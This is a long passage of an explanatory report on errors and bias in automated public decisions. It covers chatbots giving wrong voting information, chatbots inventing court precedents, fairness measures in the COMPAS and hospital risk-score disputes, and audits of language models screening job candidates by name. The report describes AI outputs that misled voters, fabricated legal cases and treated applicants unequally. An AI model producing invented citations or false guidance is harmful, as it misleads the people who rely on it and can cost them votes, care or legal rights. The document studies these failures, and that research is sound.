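In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, five of them through developer interfaces. They chose ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Meta's chatbot twice gave the election date as 4 November, a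 day late.

The study counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, as likely to mislead voters seriously. That figure looks too low, because the study's coding guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. With incomplete answers included, 29% of the answers could lose someone their vote.

In the June test, the share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and every chatbot did worse in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

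Chatbots that search the web can still give false answers if the search finds inaccurate pages. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, checked more than 3,000 guides for the Washington Post. They found frequent errors, and the chatbots often cited inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, despite OpenAI's partnership to supply trusted election information. Chatbots could help by sending people to the official source, but States United, a US democracy organisation, found in a study of nearly 1,000 answers that they did so less than half the time.

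An invented requirement may do the most damage, because it gives people a reason not to try. The think tank Demos found chatbots falsely claiming that Scottish voters needed identification at polling stations, according to Anchor Change. In 2024, four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, PBS reported. The testers did not follow real voters, so the number of lost votes is unknown. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concern elections and voting, a small share of a very large total.

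A wrong answer from a government chatbot is worse, because people have good reason to trust it. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup tested New York City's chatbot for business owners. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants who receive rental assistance, although city law forbids turning them away for that reason. A landlord who relied on that answer could illegally reject a tenant who had never used the chatbot.

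Bad medical advice can keep someone from getting care. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. To prove his allegations, Winters would have to show what the chatbot told him and that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time.

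### Invented precedents

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments, but a chatbot asked for a ruling on a particular point may invent one, with a plausible case name, court, date and quotation. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

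A fake case can enter a ruling if neither the other side nor the judge looks it up. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer, which makes this easier. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases and that the husband's lawyer appears to have written. The wife appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent her petition back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges made no finding on how the fake cases got into the order. The wife had to pay for an appeal to get the new hearing, and someone without a lawyer might never have discovered the problem.

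A client can suffer for a lawyer's mistake even when the court notices it in time. In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal decided in December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in the defence brief. It struck out the citations and the arguments that depended on them. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked properly but denied using AI to write that part, and the court did not decide where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) criticises a tracker of AI incidents for listing the case anyway.

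*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people caught with invented citations are representing themselves. Many use a chatbot because they cannot get a lawyer. In one 2023 case, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint, which had cited two fabricated cases, and ordered payment of legal costs.

Experienced lawyers make the same mistake. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. People can now come across fake cases while searching the internet, even if they don't use a chatbot.

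Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

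The number of recorded cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Some of the recent drop may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database also leaves out fake cases that a judge ignored without comment and those that nobody noticed. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British tracker, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

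An AI legal research tool can cite a real case but misstate what it decided, so fewer fake cases need not mean fewer false statements about the law. Specialist tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33% in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

### Whether people catch the errors

Hospitals, councils and courts all rely on a person to check generated text before it is used. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in the AI's drafts and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Some of the untouched drafts may have needed no changes, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported faults. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of that variation is due to writing style, and some may be because certain doctors hardly checked the drafts. The researchers did not track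 which errors remained in the signed notes.

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed any given error, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful because a real clinic is busier.

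Using a second AI model as the checker is cheaper, but the results can depend on which model is used. In Fox and colleagues' audit, one model flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes and the other flagged 27.8%, although both had the same strict instruction.

Checking works best when the reviewer can compare the text with an independent source. Checking a citation this way takes a minute or two, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for it. The lawyers in *Mata* instead went back to ChatGPT, which could only produce more fabricated material. Charlotin's database cannot show how often checking succeeds, because it doesn't count the fake cases that lawyers removed before filing.

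An interview summary is much harder to check than a citation. The only independent source is the recording, and listening to all of it would take most of the time the software saved. An assessor who only vaguely remembers the call will probably accept a sentence about daily walks, because it sounds like something a claimant might say. Duarte would spot the error at once. Sending her the summary before it enters the file would take the agency very little effort, and seems more likely to catch the error than requiring another official's signature.

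## How bias enters a score and how it is measured

The sentence about daily walks is now in Ines Duarte's file, which the agency's fraud score draws on. Even if every file were accurate, the agency's choices in building the score could still bias it.

### From case files to a cut-off

The agency has to choose what to predict. It wants to find fraud, but it has no list of everyone who committed fraud, only a list of overpayments that investigators found. Some of those were honest mistakes by claimants or by the agency itself. Engineers call the variable that a model learns to predict the label. Label bias is a systematic gap between the label and what the agency wants to predict. If people who struggle with the forms receive accidental overpayments more often, a model trained on overpayments will rate them as more likely to have committed fraud.

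Many labels are records of past official decisions, so they partly reflect where officials looked. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. A model trained on such arrests would overstate Black people's risk of reoffending.

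Arrests can also mislead as an input. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one of them lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes the neighbourhood will still give this person the higher score, since more police also means more arrests in future. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding a variable can make a model worse if it raises the predicted label while the true outcome moves in the opposite direction. Developers often assume that extra data can't hurt.

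Having too little data about a group causes a different problem. If few past claimants were refugees, the model will apply patterns it learned from everyone else. A five-year gap in paperwork might be a warning sign for most people but mean very little for someone who fled a war. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of commercial image software that had trouble classifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because the usual collections of faces contained few of them. Research can also underrepresent some groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) tested a widely used criminal risk tool on Hispanic defendants, partly because earlier work had concentrated on Black and white ones.

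Removing race or sex from the inputs does not remove bias from a score. Other variables, such as a postcode, can act as proxies, and Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every useful variable correlates somewhat with a protected characteristic. Leaving out such a characteristic can even create bias. Women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories, but the county used a risk score that ignored sex. Among people who scored seven out of ten, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who treated everyone with that score alike would have been too harsh on the women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

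The agency then needs a cut-off above which it acts. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if detaining someone costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, a judge should detain when the risk of a crime is above c/b. The cut-off is 50% if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, and 25% if it is worth four times as much. A benefit agency that counts the money it recovers, but not the rent an honest claimant can't pay, will underestimate c, set its cut-off too low and flag too many people. The low cut-off hurts one group more if a larger share of its honest members score just above it.

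Bias can also build up after launch, because the agency only learns about the claims it investigates. In an invented example, a north and a south district each have 1,000 claims, 10% of them overpaid. For historical reasons, the agency investigates 200 claims in the north and 100 in the south, chosen at random, and finds 20 and 10 overpayments. If it treats every claim it did not investigate as correct, it records overpayment rates of 2% in the north and 1% in the south. If it then divides next year's 300 investigations in the same ratio, it finds 20 and 10 again, and the false difference persists. If it instead carries out all 300 in the north, it finds 30 overpayments there and none in the south, which makes the north look even riskier.

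### Health spending in place of illness

The best-documented case of a bad target comes from American hospitals. Many of them use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such product's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

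The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed more severe illness among Black patients with the same scores. These measures don't rely on counting diagnoses, which could understate illness in people who get less care because a diagnosis depends on having seen a doctor.

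Costs were nearly equal, though. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted spending equally well for both groups would have passed it. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including difficulties with transport, jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

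To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data, again without race. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. The top 3% chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would do worse by predicting illness.

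The study's best-known figure, a larger rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This requires data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is not available when a model makes its prediction. The near-doubling from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

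Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected very little of the score's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

Some hospitals may have only cost data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same records to compare two models that predicted costs. One used all 150 available inputs, while the other left out past spending and demographics. The smaller model selected more of the patients who later had at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

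### Fairness measures on one set of claims

The hospital software was fair when judged by costs at equal scores, but unfair when judged by illness at equal scores. Even when everyone agrees on what a score should predict, there are several ways to compare groups, and they often give conflicting results.

Suppose Duarte's agency fully investigates 200 claims to test its score, 100 each from groups A and B. Staff had already found these claims odd, so overpayments are common among them. The score has three levels, corresponding to a 0%, 50% or 60% chance of overpayment. The agency flags the claims at the highest level.

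| Score | Group A, claims | Group A, overpaid | Group B, claims | Group B, overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| 60% (flagged) | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 30 |

The next table applies the usual measures, which use four counts. True positives (TP) are overpaid claims the agency flags, and false positives (FP) are correct claims it flags. False negatives (FN) are overpaid claims it misses, and true negatives (TN) are correct claims it leaves alone.

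| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Complaint it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all claims | 50% | 30% | The agency flags my group more often |
| Four-fifths ratio | Lower rate of the good outcome / higher rate | 50% / 70% = 0.71 | (one figure for both groups) | My group gets the good outcome much less often |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% | Honest people in my group get flagged more often |
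| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 20/50 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% | The agency overlooks more overpayments in the other group |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 30/50 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% | The agency flags my group on weaker grounds |
| Calibration within groups | Share overpaid at each score | 0%, 50%, 60% | 0%, 50%, 60% | The same score means something different for my group |

The score performs identically for both groups on the last three measures. But a claimant in group A whose payments are correct is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Lowering the cut-off to include the 50% level would make this much worse, raising the false positive rate to 80% in group A and 34% in group B.

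The four-fifths ratio comes from American hiring guidelines of 1978, which treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible disparate impact. At 0.71, the fraud score would fail. The rule works less well for rare bad outcomes. If an agency stopped payments to 10% of one group and 5% of another, 90% and 95% would keep their payments. The ratio would be 0.95, which passes, although the first group lost its payments twice as often.

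Comparing selection rates also doesn't measure whether the flags are correct. An agency could equalize the rates by flagging 20 more claims from group B at random, which would help nobody in group A.

A score can be calibrated within groups and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the score is calibrated for both. But if Black applicants tend to live in areas with higher default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have shown that they could repay.

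### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores through a public records request and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as higher risk. The table gives its results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

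| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk rating.

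COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the right test is whether a rating means the same thing for each group, which requires equal positive predictive values. The values are nearly equal, at 63% and 59%, and the small difference runs in the opposite direction to the bias ProPublica reported. Both figures were in ProPublica's analysis, so the dispute was about which measure counts as fair.

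Some critics thought that ProPublica's cut-off was too low. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the gap in error rates remained with a much higher cut-off. It also remained among defendants with few or no earlier offences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

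Chouldechova also shows how the error rates translate into punishment. If a higher-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low one the minimum, then, among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups differ by

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If COMPAS scores decided between release and 12 months in custody, the gap of about 21 percentage points in false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend, on average, two and a half months longer in custody than white defendants who did not reoffend.

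ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports that the two-year data sets mistakenly included too many people who had reoffended, which makes the base rates and positive predictive values too high. The false positive and false negative rates are less affected, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

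### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have fixed the error rates without giving up something else. Chouldechova proves this with an identity that follows from the definitions.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with the predicted trait is pN, and the score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. So

TP = pN(1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value, PPV, is TP/(TP + FP). Rearranging gives the number of false positives:

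FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

There are (1 − p)N people without the trait, and the false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by that number. Putting the pieces together, N cancels and

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so the false positive rate depends only on the base rate. In the invented claims, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 for both groups. Group A's base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. Group B's base rate of 30% gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%. Better programming cannot make these two rates equal while the PPV stays at 0.6 and the FNR at 0.4.

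The agency could keep the PPV at 60% and bring group A's false positive rate down to 17%, but it would then miss about 74% of that group's overpayments instead of 40%. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that the same approach would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. A modest difference in PPV allows much more even error rates.

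Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. They show that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The first is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 60% of the people in each group who score 60% have the trait being predicted. The second is that people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the trait have the same average score in both groups.

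The reason takes one line of algebra. Let x be the average score of people with the trait and y the average score of people without it. In a calibrated score, a group's overall average equals its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which means that y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the equation is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. In the invented data, overpaid claims have an average score of 0.56 in both groups, but correct claims average 0.44 in group A and 0.19 in group B.

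Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, including a human official's estimates, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

### Choosing a measure

An agency rarely needs all the measures at once, so these results do not mean that every score is equally unfair. The measure that matters most depends on what happens to the people the agency flags. When a flag stops someone's payments, the false positive rate measures what share of honest people suffer. When a flag brings extra nursing, as in the hospital programme, the false negative rate matters more because people lose out if the software misses them. For a hospital with a fixed number of places, it also matters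 whether patients with equal scores are equally ill, which is the comparison Obermeyer and colleagues chose.

Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration clearly crucial for a risk tool, though they do not rank the three conditions. Without it, an official who knows that a score of seven indicates a different risk for men than for women has a reason to treat them differently at that score. The Broward County data support this, since COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

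The conflict also depends on the base rates, which may be wrong. COMPAS's base rates come from new criminal charges, and many offences never lead to a charge. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another, that difference explains part of the measured gap in base rates.

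Better detection could also overturn an apparently fair result. Suppose that investigators checked group B's claims less carefully and missed 20 overpayments, 8 among the flagged claims and 12 among the rest. Both groups would have a true base rate of 50%, but group B's real PPV would be 26 out of 30, or 87%, compared with 60% for group A. The agency would have been flagging group A on much weaker evidence, even though its audit showed equal treatment. Tests that swap the name on an otherwise identical application avoid this problem because they don't require data on the true outcome.

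Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests are an imperfect label but argue that real differences in risk probably remain. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, which are less open to selective enforcement than minor drug crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel think fairness means that two people with the same risk get the same decision. If more people in one group are above the cut-off, that group will usually have a higher false positive rate even when the same cut-off applies to everyone.

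The false positive rate can mislead. For example, it falls if the police start arresting more low-risk people from a group, because those people enlarge the denominator without adding to the number detained. In the invented data, if the agency tested 50 more correct claims from group A and flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would drop from 40% to 20%, but the 20 people it had already wrongly flagged would be no better off.

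Making predictions less accurate can also lower a group's false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending and set the cut-off for detention at 25%. They then gradually blurred the estimates for Black defendants by averaging those of high-risk and low-risk people. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than random. The blurred estimates ranked a Black defendant who reoffended above one who didn't 57% of the time, compared with 76% originally, so chance would largely have determined which Black defendants were detained.

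Separate cut-offs would avoid making the risk estimates less precise, but Corbett-Davies and Goel object to those as well. To equalise the false positive rates with the least harm, the county would need a cut-off of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. It would jail some white defendants at a level of risk it considers acceptable and release some higher-risk Black defendants. Most victims of any new crimes by those released would come from the defendants' own communities.

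This is a strong argument against treating an unequal false positive rate as proof of discrimination, but a weaker defence of any particular score. A single cut-off is fair in this sense only if the estimated risks are accurate, and the hospital software shows how badly a well-calibrated estimate can fail when the target is wrong. The argument also relies on mistakes harming everyone equally, but losing a month's payments is an inconvenience for someone with savings and can mean eviction for someone without. An honest claimant in group A is still more likely to lose her payments, whatever the cause. A gap in error rates seems most useful as a reason to check the target, the data and the cut-off.

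### Small samples and overlapping groups

An audit needs enough people in each group, and each error rate uses only part of the group. If 100 members of a minority claim a benefit and 10% of the claims are fraudulent, the false negative rate is calculated from only 10 people.

The standard error of a measured rate r among n people is approximately

√(r(1 − r)/n)

and a 95% margin of error is about twice that. In the earlier example of a score that wrongly flagged 3 of 60 honest native speakers and 6 of 30 other honest claimants, the rates were 5% and 20%. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. An agency could reasonably say that it might be chance, and the claimants could just as reasonably say that the true gap might be twice as large. With ten times as many people, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

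The Broward County data included very few Asian or Native American defendants. ProPublica compared each group's odds of a higher-risk rating with those of white defendants, adjusting for criminal history and other factors. Its coefficient for Native Americans corresponds to odds about four times as high, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 18 times. For Asian defendants, the range is 0.3 to 2 times. These ranges are compatible with both severe bias and no bias, so the lack of a statistically significant gap would be poor evidence that the tool is fair to either group.

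People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a test covers 400 honest claimants, with 100 men and 100 women from each of two ethnic groups. The score wrongly flags 10 men and 30 women from one ethnic group, and 30 men and 10 women from the other. The false positive rate is 20% for men, for women and for each ethnic group. An auditor who checked sex and ethnicity separately would find no difference, although the score wrongly flags women in one ethnic group three times as often as women in the other.

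Studies of bias often leave out combinations of traits, such as race and sex. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity because of how they sorted patients by race. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with COMPAS's highest ratings reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men, but its main tables of errors by race do not separate women from men.

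Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each to measure error rates precisely. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 80 combinations. Even with 8,000 honest claimants, each combination would have an average of 100 people, so a false positive rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The rarest combinations would have far fewer people. At the usual 5% significance level, 80 tests would also produce about four false alarms even if the true false positive rate were the same for every combination. An auditor therefore has to choose a few combinations in advance, and claimants' complaints are a sensible first source for choosing them.

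## Testing language models for bias in decisions about people

A correspondence audit tests for bias without data on true outcomes. The tester submits applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually a name, and compares the responses. If Ines Duarte's agency used a language model to assess claims, it could submit her file twice, once under her name and once as Anna Miller. A consistent difference across many such pairs would have to come from the names.

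### From employers to language models

Researchers developed the method to study human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American names about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the gap was explained by the social class the names suggested.

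For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied a lot between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women heard back about equally often overall, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over forty were 0.6 points less likely to hear back, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

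An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names might notice, so these researchers compared averages over many different applications. A language model normally keeps no record of earlier requests, so a tester can submit both versions of a résumé to the same model thousands of times.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that candidate should get a phone interview.

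If both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the difference between the groups. The gap therefore depends only on the pairs with different answers:

gap = (b − c) / N

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the white name advances, c is the number in which only the candidate with the Black name advances, and N is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so (b − c)/N was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

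McNemar's test checks whether such a gap could be due to chance. If the names had no systematic effect, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, with about 698 on each side. Either count would rarely differ from 698 by more than about 37 by chance, but 953 is 255 higher.

| Model | Candidates advanced | Only the white name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Gap in favour of white names (points) |
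|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

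GPT-3.5's gap is almost the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the effect of such a gap depends on how many people a model rejects. GPT-3.5 advanced nearly everyone, rejecting roughly 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so candidates with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

A gap near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, and favored each group almost equally often. Because it advanced so few candidates, nearly half of those it advanced were paired with an identical candidate that it rejected. Some of these differences are probably random, since a model can answer the same request differently even at settings meant to prevent this. Neither group loses on average, but individual applicants can still miss an interview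 for no reason.

The results for sex have a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models in this part of the test favoured women and two had no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. It advanced only about a quarter of candidates, which works out at roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate was therefore about 0.79 of the women's, just low enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

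Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias between 2023 and 2024. This is plausible, but their sample contains only one model from 2023.

### Rating one person or ranking several

Other audits contradict each other, sometimes about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. One of the first two tested Claude 2.0, which was also released in 2023, so release year cannot fully explain the disagreement.

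Lukk suspected that the format of the question mattered. He wrote 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, varied the claimants' names, and gave the appeals to 14 models. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking appeals side by side. The differences were small in both formats.

Models in this experiment gave more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who could be blamed for it, such as someone who lost a job through drinking. This effect was several times to about ten times as large as the effect of the race and sex suggested by people's names. Human donors make similar judgments, which may be acceptable for a charity. But a benefit agency has to follow the law, and if the law doesn't require claimants to be blameless, a model that marks down people like Duarte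 for causing their own injuries could deny them money they are entitled to.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The study used 12 profiles in each domain and 40 names, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. For each domain and format, the study planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and female applicants with male applicants, for a total of 36 comparisons.

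None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, for example, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with a 95% range from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

A result like this could mean that the models are unbiased or that the test is not sensitive enough. To find out, Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in the medical rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. The analysis can therefore detect larger biases but can miss biases of the size that Lukk reported.

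After adding 600 more rankings for hiring, they could rule out a penalty against Black applicants as large as 0.067 places, the largest ranking penalty Lukk had found for any group. They could not rule out a penalty that size for lending or medicine, where the smallest penalties they could reliably detect were 0.13 and 0.23 places. A slight advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings may be real. It was about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk found.

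Another difference is that Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank applications equally, while Lukk required a strict order. They think this requirement may have caused part of his reversal. When they gave Lukk's own appeals to their five models, the differences were in the same direction as his, but chance could explain them.

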